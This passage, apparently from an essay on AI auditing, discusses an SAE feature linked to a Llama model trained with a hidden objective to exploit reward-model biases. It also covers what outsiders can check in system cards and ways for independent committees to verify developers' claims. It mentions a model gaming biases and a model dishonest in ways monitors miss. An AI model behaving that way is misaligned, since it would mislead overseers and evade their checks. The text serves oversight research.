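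The SAE result is less certain. Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies, they found one that responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding pointless decimals. It also responded to the invented documents. In the ordinary model, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. They did not run another auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective.

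Researchers who look through 20 features already knowing the answer might find a plausible match by chance. Because the model is public, others can now test this. They could apply the same procedure to a Llama model trained on unrelated documents and ask people who do not know which model is which to pick out suspicious features. If these people found equally convincing features in the harmless model, the original feature would be poor evidence of a hidden objective.

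### What outsiders can check in a system card

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Sheshadri and colleagues write that methods from the auditing game informed later audits of Anthropic's production models, so this kind of evidence can affect real decisions. For a closed model released in 2026, what outsiders can check depends on what the card reports:

| Evidence in the card | What an outsider can do | What requires the developer's help |
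|---|---|---|
| The model behaved in a certain way | Send it similar prompts, if that version is still available | Testing earlier or unreleased versions |
| A feature represents deception | Judge the label against any example texts in the card | Finding out what else activates the feature |
| Changing the feature changed the behaviour | Recalculate the effect if the card includes the raw outputs | Repeating the change, or trying it with random features |
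| No worrying feature was active | Almost nothing | Testing whether the SAE would have detected the problem |

The last row matters most for safety and is the hardest to check. A feature can be inactive because the model is honest, or because the model is dishonest in a way that no SAE feature captures. As in the auditing game, a developer could tell the difference by training a model with a known problem, giving it to people who do not know what the problem is, and reporting how often the method finds it. Including this detection rate in the card would let readers judge how much to trust a negative result, even without access to the weights.

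Existing rules could also allow an outside check. Authors seeking the Results Reproduced badge must provide the infrastructure for the experiment if evaluators need it, and evaluators may work on the authors' setup. A developer could therefore let a small committee run experiments on the developer's machines without releasing the model. Chen suggests similar arrangements for confidential data, including secure environments and independent third parties. Hicsonmez and colleagues considered a shared server that would run proprietary code for every conference, but they think it would be too expensive in the near future.

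A committee that only ran the developer's script would still face the limits in the fault table. It would learn much more by testing prompts the developer had not seen and choosing the random comparison features itself. Once the committee had access, these checks would take little computing time and would not require the developer to hand over the weights.
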